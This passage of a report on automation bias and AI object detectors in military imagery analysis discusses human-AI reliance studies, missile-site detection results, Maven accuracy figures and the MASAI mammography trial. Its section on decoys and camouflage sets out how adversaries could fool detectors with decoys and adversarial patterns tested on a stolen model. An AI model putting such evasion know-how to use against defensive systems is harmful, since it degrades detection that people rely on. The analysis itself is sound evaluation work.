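| Followed the advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow the AI into an error, but they were no better at accepting its corrections. People must have rejected more than 45 percent of the correct advice, because the 45 percent in the table is a share of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was wrong.

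Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognizing aircraft. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

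The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Among the civilians, the difference was negligible (11.7 and 11.4 percent). This modestly supports telling analysts how a detector performed in trials, since people with some training seem to use the information.

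Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Soldiers had taken part in earlier studies of detection aids. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual environment with and without an automatic detector. Few experiments have used military participants, and the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study were students in an introductory course who had not yet served as officers.

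The aircraft test also did not measure how often people overlook an object, the error that matters most in search. Participants always saw an aircraft and gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. An analyst reviewing a detector's boxes usually sees the boxes first and may never look at areas without them.

### Losing trust after a visible mistake

The cadets' reluctance to accept corrections fits a pattern that researchers had found two decades earlier. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored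 their trust, even when the aid was too unreliable to warrant it.

Three earlier experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, with nearly 275 students, compared reliance on a machine with reliance on another person. In questionnaires the students favored the machine over a human helper, but in practice they tended to rely on themselves. Psychologists have since described a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will be nearly perfect. Because of this expectation, an obvious mistake damages people's trust more than the machine's real error rate justifies.

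The type of mistake therefore matters as well as the number. Analysts may quickly lose confidence in a detector that labels a swimming pool as an aircraft, even if it is better than they are at finding aircraft under netting. They may trust a detector for too long if its mistakes are subtle.

People tend to over-rely on a machine when they have little reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Bainbridge had predicted this for industrial plants.

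### Doing worse than the machine alone

People tend to use good aids inefficiently, even without a dramatic failure. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this by asking volunteers whether blue or orange dots were more common in pictures where the split was only about 52 to 48. An aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its answer first. The volunteers knew how accurate the aid was, and after every picture they learned whether they had been right.

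Bartlett and McCarley used a measure of sensitivity called *d′*, which shows how well someone separates two kinds of picture regardless of any preference for one answer:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance along a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 is guessing. The volunteers alone scored about 2, and the aid scored 3. If a person and a machine make independent errors, and the person gives each opinion the weight it deserves, their combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Treating orange as the "object" to be found, the first experiment's results convert to these approximate figures:

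| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 14% | 84% |
| Person with aid | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| Ideal combination | 96% | 4% | 96% |

The aid made people more accurate, but they would have done even better if they had always copied its answer. Two more experiments, each with a different group of 36 or 37 people, gave almost the same result. The volunteers' accuracy was closest to what they would have achieved by settling disagreements with the aid more or less at random.

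In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. A sensible user would defer to the aid when the number was high and rely on their own judgment when it was low. The volunteers made little or no use of the number, and the group that received only the answer "orange" or "blue" improved just as much. Awarding the volunteers points for correct answers also made no clear difference.

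This is a problem for schemes that rely on confidence scores, such as Morales's index for machine-made intelligence products. Software can use a score to decide which products go to a reviewer, but a reviewer who sees the score may not use it well. The evidence is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley point to several studies in which graded warnings helped, including one in which a visual search aid ranked possible target locations on five levels. Their own volunteers also were not told what a typical rating was, which an agency could easily explain.

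People also fail to make full use of automated help when they compare faces. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90 percent accurate. The help improved participants' accuracy considerably, but they consistently remained less accurate than the system. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also reports highly inefficient use of an aid, and cites similar results in visual search and target detection.

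These experiments support removing the person from a narrow task only when the software is clearly better at it and the person knows nothing the software doesn't. The dot pictures had no context, history or fuel trucks, so a volunteer who disagreed with the aid could only be relying on the same dots.

### The 70 percent rule

Wickens and Dixon compared studies of imperfect automation and suggested in 2007 that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than no aid. Engineers and psychologists have often repeated the number as a rule of thumb.

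The crossover point is much less precise than it sounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. To help answer this, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously with 12 studies. They estimated the crossover point at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent, so an aid that is right half the time could be above or below that point.

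Later work casts doubt on the claim that an unreliable aid is worse than none. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 percent reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but the 60 percent aid did not. People gave every aid too little weight. This was close to the right policy for the 60 percent aid, but it meant they gained less than they could have from the 96 percent aid. Wickens and Colcombe describe the opposite danger, citing evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

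The rule also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues found that the aviation software passed the 65 percent mark if every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored counted as a correct answer, and failed if none did. A detector of rare objects has the same problem. The launcher detector's overall accuracy was far above any proposed threshold, even though nearly all of its alerts were false. Rein and colleagues looked for similar crossover points in hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision, but found no statistically reliable relationship between any of these and the benefit to the user. An agency therefore has to test its own detector with its own reviewers to find out whether reviewing the alerts is worthwhile, because it can't look up a minimum precision.

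Another reason not to apply the rule directly to imagery is that Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the information available to the aid. A detector that uses radar might help an analyst who has only photographs, even if its overall accuracy is low, because it will sometimes detect things the analyst can't see.

### Boxes, silence and rare objects

A box on an image helps people find what is inside it but can make them worse at noticing other things. Yeh and Wickens studied this around 2000 with displays that overlaid cues on a soldier's view of the terrain. The cues improved detection of expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones, including some that were more important, an effect researchers call attentional tunneling. In radiology, a mark on one part of a scan may similarly lead the reader to stop searching too soon.

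In the earlier airfield example, thirteen boxes around fighters could make it harder for the analyst to notice a missile battery beside the runway. The detector hasn't made an error, because nobody trained it to find missile batteries, but the analyst might have found the battery in an unmarked image. Designers could reduce this effect by making the boxes fainter, or by having the analyst search the image once before the boxes appear, which takes more time.

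People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they search without a machine. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

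A detector partly solves this problem, since launchers are in 4 percent of the tiles it flags but only 0.05 percent of all tiles. Still, 4 percent is low enough to be a concern. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of the flagged launchers, as the volunteers did with very rare tools, the reviewer would confirm only about 32 launchers instead of 43, and about 18 of the 50 would be missed overall. Supervisors could add tiles with known launchers to the reviewer's queue to measure how many the reviewer misses, which might also keep "yes" from becoming an unusual answer.

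False alarms don't always hurt performance. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for possible collisions. An alert that was 75 percent reliable helped them. One version made as many false alarms as misses, and another, tested in a separate experiment, made four times as many false alarms. Pilots complied less readily with the version that gave more false alarms, as the cry-wolf theory predicts. But they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task, probably because they could trust the alert when it was silent and look away from the traffic.

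The result supports setting a low threshold when misses are serious, but only within limits. About half of the passing aircraft in these experiments were on course for a conflict, so even the version with more false alarms was right in 42 of its 58 alerts. At the low threshold in the launcher example, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and reviewers may not tolerate that as well as the pilots tolerated a few extra alarms.

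### Replacing a radiologist in Sweden

The best-measured case of removing a human reader comes from medicine. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over much of the second radiologist's work. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

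AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes the trial, which involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

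The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
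| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates, and the medical reference service epocrates reports the specificity and the statistically significant difference in sensitivity. AI-supported screening also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

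Some headlines presented the interval cancer result as a 12 percent reduction. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial showed that the new arrangement was no worse than double reading on this measure, which is what it was designed to test. There is stronger evidence that screening caught more cancers under the new arrangement.

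A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it provides no evidence about images that nobody examines. The reading was semiautomated by the definitions used for imagery, and only the decision about which scans needed a second reader was fully automated. The military equivalent would be an agency where two analysts search every image, and software reduces this to one analyst for images it rates as low-risk.

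It also combined two changes, using one radiologist instead of two and adding the software's marks and scores. One radiologist would normally be expected to find fewer cancers than two, so the improvement must have come from the marks, from the attention that high scores drew, or from both. An agency that cut staff without adding marks and scores would be copying the part of the design least likely to have helped.

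### Why human-AI teams give mixed results

The Swedish success seems to conflict with a large review of human-AI teams. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The teams usually did better than people without AI. They tended to do better than either one alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

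These findings are compatible. A radiologist working with software can outperform two radiologists and still do worse than the software alone. MASAI can't rule this out because it had no software-only group, although few hospitals would have agreed to test one.

Vaccaro and colleagues' result suggests giving each part of the work to whichever does it better, the detector or the analysts. If a detector counts aircraft in the open more accurately than analysts do, but the analysts are better at spotting decoys, having them check every detection would probably make the count of ordinary aircraft slightly worse. An agency could instead send them only the aircraft that have not moved for a week or that show no heat in an infrared image, and accept the detector's count for the rest. It would first need to measure the detector and the analysts separately on the same images. Few purchasing decisions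 seem to require this step, although it is standard in most experiments.

### From the clinic to the battlefield

Medical screening resembles imagery analysis more closely than most laboratory tasks do, because in both, experts search large numbers of mostly normal images for a few dangerous exceptions. But the two differ in several ways that make it risky to apply results from medical screening to imagery analysis.

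Intelligence agencies get less feedback on missed targets than cancer screening programs get on missed cancers. A woman with a missed cancer will usually develop symptoms, so the Swedish researchers could count such cases. A missed launcher may leave no trace, or the agency may learn of it only when it fires. Analysts' daily feedback is also lopsided, because they see the detector's false alarms when they check its boxes but hardly ever see its misses. If people lose trust after visible mistakes, as Dzindolet and colleagues found, analysts will learn to doubt the boxes but will continue to trust the detector where it marks nothing.

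Base rates also differ. Judging by the Swedish figures, about seven in every 1,000 women in the double-reading group had a cancer that was found by screening or revealed later by symptoms. Launchers are about 13 times rarer in the launcher example, at one in every 2,000 tiles. A detector with the Swedish readers' specificity of 98.5 percent would produce about 1,500 false alarms in that example. In the dot and aircraft experiments, both answers were common, so participants had no reason to expect "no" almost every time.

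The most important difference is that an opponent, unlike a tumor, can deliberately deceive the software. An opponent who discovers that a detector misses launchers parked beside barns will park them there. The detector may still be right 93 percent of the time on average while missing nearly all of the launchers that matter. Telling analysts the average, as Bartlett and McCarley told their volunteers, would then mislead them. Neither the laboratory experiments nor MASAI tested whether a person would be harder to deceive in this way or would fall for the same trick.

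An older Air Force exercise suggests how to run a more relevant experiment. In *Imagery Analyst Workstation User-Interface Analysis and User-Interface Requirements Document*, Malek, Brett and colleagues (1999) gave six serving analysts a fictional scenario and 22 radar images. They wanted to find out which of 110 workstation features analysts needed, from zooming to measuring distances. The exercise did not test automation or compare accuracy.

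Malek and colleagues recorded how the analysts worked. The analysts moved back and forth between rereading the request, examining the images and drafting the report, a process little like accepting or rejecting boxes. The information they needed from an image depended on the question. For example, testing the scenario's claim that no Soviet tanks had left their garrison required much more confidence in the identification of each vehicle than an ordinary count would.

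The designers made the images by placing radar pictures of real military vehicles in real scenes from near Huntsville, Alabama, and almost all the analysts believed the results were genuine. With this method, experimenters know for certain what each image contains, which is rarely true of operational imagery. An agency could make thousands of such scenes, leave most of them empty, add decoys and place some vehicles where the detector is known to fail. It could then give the scenes to one group of analysts with the detector and another without it, tell neither group about its mistakes, and compare both with the detector alone.

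## Tests of imagery algorithms working alone

Most published studies test detectors on small, prepared images. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* that few studies run a detector over a large area. A detector that scores 99 percent on prepared images can still produce mostly false detections when it searches a province.

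### How engineers train and score a detector

To train a detector, engineers collect pictures with and without the object and label each one. The software repeatedly predicts what is in a picture, compares its prediction with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. Engineers then test it on labeled pictures kept out of training, because software can memorize the pictures it was trained on.

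The best-documented military example is *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Missouri. The researchers wanted to find bases for anti-aircraft missiles, which typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. They had pictures of 94 such sites in China, all outside the area they planned to search. For each site, they added four pictures without one, showing the ground 5 kilometers to the north, south, east and west. They shifted, flipped and rotated every picture to make about 4.5 million training examples. They used a neural network already trained to recognize objects in everyday photographs, so it needed fewer examples of missile sites.

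The team tested the detector by dividing the original pictures into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had served as the test set. The best network found 96.7 percent of the sites and rejected 99.7 percent of the empty pictures. The team reported the average of the two, 98.2 percent, as the network's accuracy.

That figure is a poor guide to how many false reports a search will produce, because one test picture in five contained a missile site, compared with about one patch of ground in 85,000 in the search area. The test pictures were also easier than real imagery in some ways, since each site was in the middle of its picture. The team left 361 genuine sites out of its worldwide collection because they were too big for the network's input window, so no test on that collection could count them as misses. With only 94 sites, finding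 or missing one more changes the hit rate by about a percentage point.

### The search for missile sites in southeastern China

Marcum and colleagues then ran the detector over about 88,600 square kilometers near the coast opposite Taiwan and compared two ways of finding the 16 sites in that area.

Three students searched the area by eye. Each had about 700 hours of experience mapping from satellite images, but none with missile sites. They took 60 hours on average, found 15, 12 and 14 of the sites, and made two false reports between them. Four novices with no experience of satellite images looked only at the places the detector had proposed. They took 42 minutes on average, found 15, 15, 11 and 14 sites, and made three false reports. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and the novices were about 81 times faster after adjusting for ground that only the students had covered.

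The novices spent 42 minutes reviewing, which SpaceNews reported in 2017 as the time "the computer" took to perform the search. The computers needed about 13 hours to process the images, not counting training and preparation. The well-known 42-minute result therefore comes from a semiautomated search, and it shows how much a detector can help people, including novices.

The detector alone would have done very badly, because only 15 of the 2,079 places it flagged were missile sites. The novices rejected nearly all the rest at an average of 1.2 seconds each, so most of the false alarms must have been obvious to a person.

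The detector found the sixteenth site with a confidence of 99.999 percent, but the site never reached the reviewers because another program, which grouped neighboring detections, discarded any that stood alone. This step was fully automated, and few people would think of it as part of the AI. All three students who searched by eye found the site. The six people who used the detector's list, including two experienced reviewers, had no chance to find it because it was not on the list.

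Cannaday and colleagues searched the same area again three years later with a better network. It scored 99.4 percent on held-out pictures and found all 16 sites, with 338 false alarms. They then trained additional detectors for a missile site's launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launcher vehicles. Another program combined the results, much as an analyst might look for launchers before deciding that a ring of concrete is a missile site.

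| Detector | Accuracy on held-out pictures | Real sites reported (of 16) | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 98.2% | 15 | about 2,060 | 0.7% |
| 2020, whole site only | 99.4% | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| 2020, site and parts, tuned to find every site | Not comparable | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 2020, site and parts, best balance of hit rate and precision | Not comparable | 15 | 11 | 58% |

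The detector in the second row was little more than one percentage point more accurate on held-out pictures than the detector in the first, but it produced over 80 percent fewer false reports. A buyer comparing only the accuracy scores would have thought the two nearly equal.

The last two rows probably overstate how well the method works, because Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and picked the best by their results in this one area. With only 16 sites, some of the chosen combinations' advantage could be luck. A search of a different area would be a fairer test.

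The version with the best balance was wrong in 11 of its 26 reports, which is too often for a list that nobody checks. The version that found every site produced 55 candidates, which a person working at the novices' pace could review in just over a minute. The burden of review grows quickly for harder objects and larger areas. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a 99 percent accurate detector looking for small objects would make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometers, and they worry that analysts would tire of the errors and turn against the software.

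### What a confidence of 99 percent means

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its reports are correct, so that about 90 percent of the reports with a score of 90 percent are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, because a mediocre detector can be well calibrated if it gives its doubtful reports low scores.

In the 2017 search, every place on the list included at least two detections with a confidence of 99 percent or more. Fewer than one place in a hundred was a missile site. Much of the discrepancy comes from the rarity of the sites, and a short calculation shows why:

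- A score of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1 that the picture contains a site.
- In training, one picture in five contained a site, so the odds before looking at a picture were 1 to 4.
- The contents of the picture must therefore have multiplied the odds by 99 × 4, or 396.
- In the search area, the odds before looking were about 1 to 85,000. Multiplying by 396 gives a probability of about 0.5 percent.

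The actual share was 0.7 percent. The close match is partly a coincidence, because many scores were above 99 percent and each candidate combined several overlapping pictures. But the calculation shows that a score can be reasonable for the training pictures and very misleading in the field. An agency can make this correction itself if it knows roughly how common the object is.

An algorithm working alone can't easily correct for a change in what the images look like. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly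 above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 percent confident. He blamed the training data.

The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence, though people sometimes describe the result as a fall from 90 to 25 percent accuracy. Simpson said the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no accuracy figure for them. He also didn't say how many images the test involved, or whether "right" counted missed missiles, false alarms or both. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them reduced its accuracy. The case is good evidence that a detector can fail without its confidence falling, but it shows little about how often this happens.

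Suppose a unit with an automated flow adopts Morales's confidence index and exempts every product scored at 90 percent or above from human review. If the scores are calibrated, 1,000 exempt reports will include at most about 100 errors. If only a quarter of the reports are correct, as with Simpson's detector, they will include about 750 errors, and no one will review them. Before using such a rule in a new place or with a new sensor, the unit would have to check a sample of high-confidence reports by hand.

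### New places, sensors and seasons

A detector learns whatever distinguishes the pictures in its training set, which may include the snow, the shadows or the usual color of the soil. But when Marcum and colleagues tested their worldwide detectors on black-and-white versions of the images, the accuracy of the three deepest networks fell by less than half a percentage point, even when they had trained only on color images. The layout of a missile site is visible without color. Their detector also found a site whose launch pads formed a half circle, unlike any of the more than 100 others the team had collected from China.

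The same study provides some support for building a separate detector for each region. The network trained on 94 Chinese sites scored 98.2 percent, while the one trained on 2,209 sites worldwide scored 96.4 percent. The team considered this strong evidence for the regional approach. But each network was tested on images from its own collection, and Chinese sites look more alike than sites worldwide, so the regional network also had an easier test. A fair comparison would require testing both networks on the same Chinese images.

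NGA seems to have reached a similar conclusion in practice. Whitworth, then its director, said that Maven has many models because they "can be tailored to different situations", according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. With specialized models, a person or software must choose which one to use. If software picks a desert model for a snowy scene, the analyst may notice only that the image has unusually few detections.

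Conditions in war can change faster than a test program can keep up. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), journalist Katrina Manson explained that when US forces began helping Ukraine in early 2022, Maven's software was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms, and had them retrained overnight on pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. After retraining, the software began to find objects. Any accuracy figure from before the invasion therefore described software no longer in use.

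Retraining takes recent images, people to label them, and permission to change the software. Pierson says developers often can't see the classified images they need, and that the usual approval process freezes a model at the version that passed. A frozen model gets steadily worse as opponents modify their vehicles. Frequent updates avoid that problem but leave less time to test each version.

### Accuracy figures for Maven

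Early accounts of Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book about the program, that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

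Both figures could be correct. The 80 percent might be the share of objects that the software labeled correctly in a selected set, while Kraus's figure is about the share of its detections that were false. The figures might also come from different months or versions of the software. Kraus adds that during one live raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen. A detector with poor precision can still be useful when a person can disregard its false detections.

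The most widely quoted comparison with people dates from 2024. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, or 30 percent in snow. If these are hit rates, they mean little without false-alarm rates, which the summary doesn't include. The summary also doesn't include the soldiers' score in snow. Snow hides tanks from people too, so Maven's disadvantage there may have been smaller than the 54-point gap between its score in snow and the soldiers' overall score.

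These figures are now old. NGA, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, lists among its achievements helping military commands with the objective of improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear from this wording whether the models have reached that level or are approaching it. Either is plausible, because software improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and even the earlier versions sometimes detected things that people missed.

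Readers can't assess the statement from NGA's public account, which omits hit rates, false-alarm rates, and the objects, sensors and weather involved. It also doesn't specify whether the people in the comparison were experienced analysts with time to study each image or tired ones watching live video. The software could also have done better than people on ships in open water and worse on vehicles under trees, which an average would not show. NGA has begun a pilot program to accredit imagery models, intended to set a government standard for testing their robustness and reliability, but the account includes no results from it.

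Some secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent could use a list of the conditions in which a detector fails, but that does not explain withholding everything. NGA could report how its models compare with analysts on common objects in good weather, or how well calibrated they are on average, without revealing much about where to hide a launcher. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from public records requests for years. The 2024 figures are probably too low for current software, but without published results outsiders cannot tell by how much. GZERO Media (2026) still reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

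### Telling one type from another

Most of these results concern finding an object or placing it in a broad class. Targeting often requires its exact type, which is harder to determine because the alternatives look more alike. Cannaday and colleagues measured a mild form of this difficulty, in which detectors had to tell a missile from a truck rather than one missile from another. Their missile detector missed 0.2 percent of missiles when the other pictures showed nearby ground without a missile site. When they added pictures of launcher vehicles and empty launch pads to the examples it had to reject, it missed 2.6 percent. The same change raised the misses for launcher vehicles from 0.3 to 2.5 percent. Both detectors were still very good, but they missed roughly ten times as many objects.

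Software can identify types of target accurately under controlled conditions. Marcum and colleagues cite a program that was 96 percent accurate on a standard collection of radar pictures covering 15 classes of target, such as tanks and armored personnel carriers. But this score, too, comes from held-out pictures, and it applies only if every vehicle belongs to one of the 15 classes. Such a program will assign an unfamiliar type of vehicle to one of those classes unless its designers add a "none of these" option.

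An object's status can be harder to establish than its type. Marcum and colleagues could not reliably distinguish active missile sites from inactive ones in a single image, because crews move the launchers between sites or park them in nearby buildings, so they counted both as missile sites. That is sensible for a map of air defenses, but a pilot planning a route needs to know which sites have missiles today. Location also needs its own test because, as Whitworth pointed out, a detection is of little use without a precise position on Earth.

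Manson reports an attempt to put recognition software on drones that would have to find their own targets. Developers reused Maven's algorithms and added a large amount of data on Chinese ships. The software could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but automatic target recognition on drones has not yet succeeded, partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

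Some people in the field told Manson that exact identification might matter less at sea. They argued that in a war, commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared zone, so software that could tell only that a ship was there might be good enough. That argument assumes the commercial ships have left, which the software can't check. A fishing boat with a broken radio would look like any other small vessel. Manson notes that commanders would also have to be very careful about their own ships.

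### Models that answer questions about pictures

The detectors described so far detect the objects they were trained on. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture, asked in ordinary words, such as how many of the fighters have a fuel truck beside them. It is a type of foundation model, which developers train on huge, varied datasets and then use for many tasks. Pierson says foundation models have already reduced the need for large sets of specially labeled images. That would be a major advantage in military work, where pictures of a new missile may be scarce.

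Recent tests show that these models have become very good at interpreting everyday pictures but still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, 316 of them with images. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

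The Google team also measured consistency. It wrote the questions in groups of four similar versions and counted a group as solved only if the model answered every version correctly four times, for 16 correct answers. The five best models solved an average of 86 percent of the groups. If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, only about 60 percent of groups would have been solved, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions to which it gave varying answers.

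In an automated flow, running a model several times on the same image and comparing the answers will expose mistakes that vary between runs, but not an aircraft that the model misses every time. A second model may not help much with such consistent mistakes. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems.

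Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23 percent). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, often off by one. In about a sixth of the failures, the model had trouble with an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another. An airfield with one fighter half under a sunshade combines several of these difficulties, and miscounting by one aircraft would trigger a false alert if the software reports any change from yesterday.

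Reasoning for longer improved models' consistency much less on vision than on mathematics. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, went from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. If a model fails to detect an aircraft in an image, it can't find it by reasoning for longer. The choice of model matters a great deal. The best model in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 90 percent consistency on vision, compared with 62 percent for the ninth-ranked model.

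These percentages can't be applied directly to satellite images. The team selected questions that at least one model had failed, which makes errors more common than in ordinary use. The models also had no tools for enlarging part of an image, which an imagery system could provide. Individual volunteers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did on a single try. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. Neither test used overhead imagery, in which a car may be only a few pixels long. Both tests are more useful as a guide to what an agency should test, namely counting, partly hidden objects and repeated runs on slightly different images of the same place.

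### Decoys, camouflage and patterns

An opponent can try to hide an object, build a false one, or change an object's appearance so that software mislabels it. Hiding works against any observer. Curt Davis, one of the researchers behind the Chinese missile-site search, told SpaceNews that computers could find most fixed missile sites in North Korea, but that mobile launchers were harder to find because they can wait in a cave and come out to fire. Better recognition doesn't help when the object is out of the camera's view. More frequent images might help, and so might an analyst who notices fresh tracks leading to the cave.

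Decoys do the most damage to detectors that produce few false reports. Suppose an opponent built ten false missile sites in the Chinese search area that passed every check. The 2017 detector already produced about 2,060 false reports, so ten more would hardly matter. The 2020 version with the best balance of hit rate and precision produced 15 correct reports and 11 false ones, and ten decoys would reduce its precision from 58 to 42 percent. A human check is much more valuable against decoys built to exploit a weakness in the software, which might look absurd to a person, than against decoys built to fool people, which might also fool the reviewer.

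Researchers have shown that calculated changes to a picture, some too small for people to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it. They often do this by changing the digital file, which an opponent normally can't do to someone else's satellite image. The opponent would have to put the pattern on the vehicle itself, and the camera would have to record it. In the images used for the missile-site search, each pixel covered about one meter. A launcher 10 meters long and 3 meters wide would fill about 30 pixels, and the camera would blur any detail smaller than a pixel into a single shade. A drone flying close by would record much more of the pattern, so the danger is probably greater for drone video than for satellite pictures.

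An opponent would face other practical problems. Shadows, dirt and the viewing angle change how a pattern looks, and the change in angle that defeated Simpson's detector could also defeat a pattern designed for one angle. The opponent would probably not know which model would examine the image, particularly if NGA keeps many models and updates them often, and usually would not learn whether the trick had worked.

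These obstacles make a dependable attack difficult, but they don't rule out a lucky or well-informed one. An opponent who obtained a copy of the detector could test patterns on it in private. Ordinary camouflage doesn't require this access, and Pierson lists new camouflage among the reasons targeting models need continual retraining. Detection can also suffer without deliberate deception. By Bloomberg's figures, snow in Ukraine halved Maven's success with tanks.

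## What fielded systems have delivered

Tests of detectors leave out the analysts who check the results and the commanders who act on them. Fielded systems include both, so their records are more useful to an agency deciding whether to remove a human step. But armed forces publish the speed of their systems much more often than the accuracy, and most figures come from the agencies that run the systems or the laboratories that built them.

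### Semiautomated radar analysis in the 1990s

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Semi-Automated IMINT (imagery intelligence) Processing program, or SAIP, because new drones were about to produce far more radar imagery than its analysts could handle. Engineers projected that a single Global Hawk drone would cover 140,000 square kilometers a day. In a typical conflict, seven analysts and a supervisor took about 30 minutes to produce a report on missile launchers, tanks and other vehicles, according to *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997). With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes of receiving the data, which would cut the labor from 240 person-minutes to 15.

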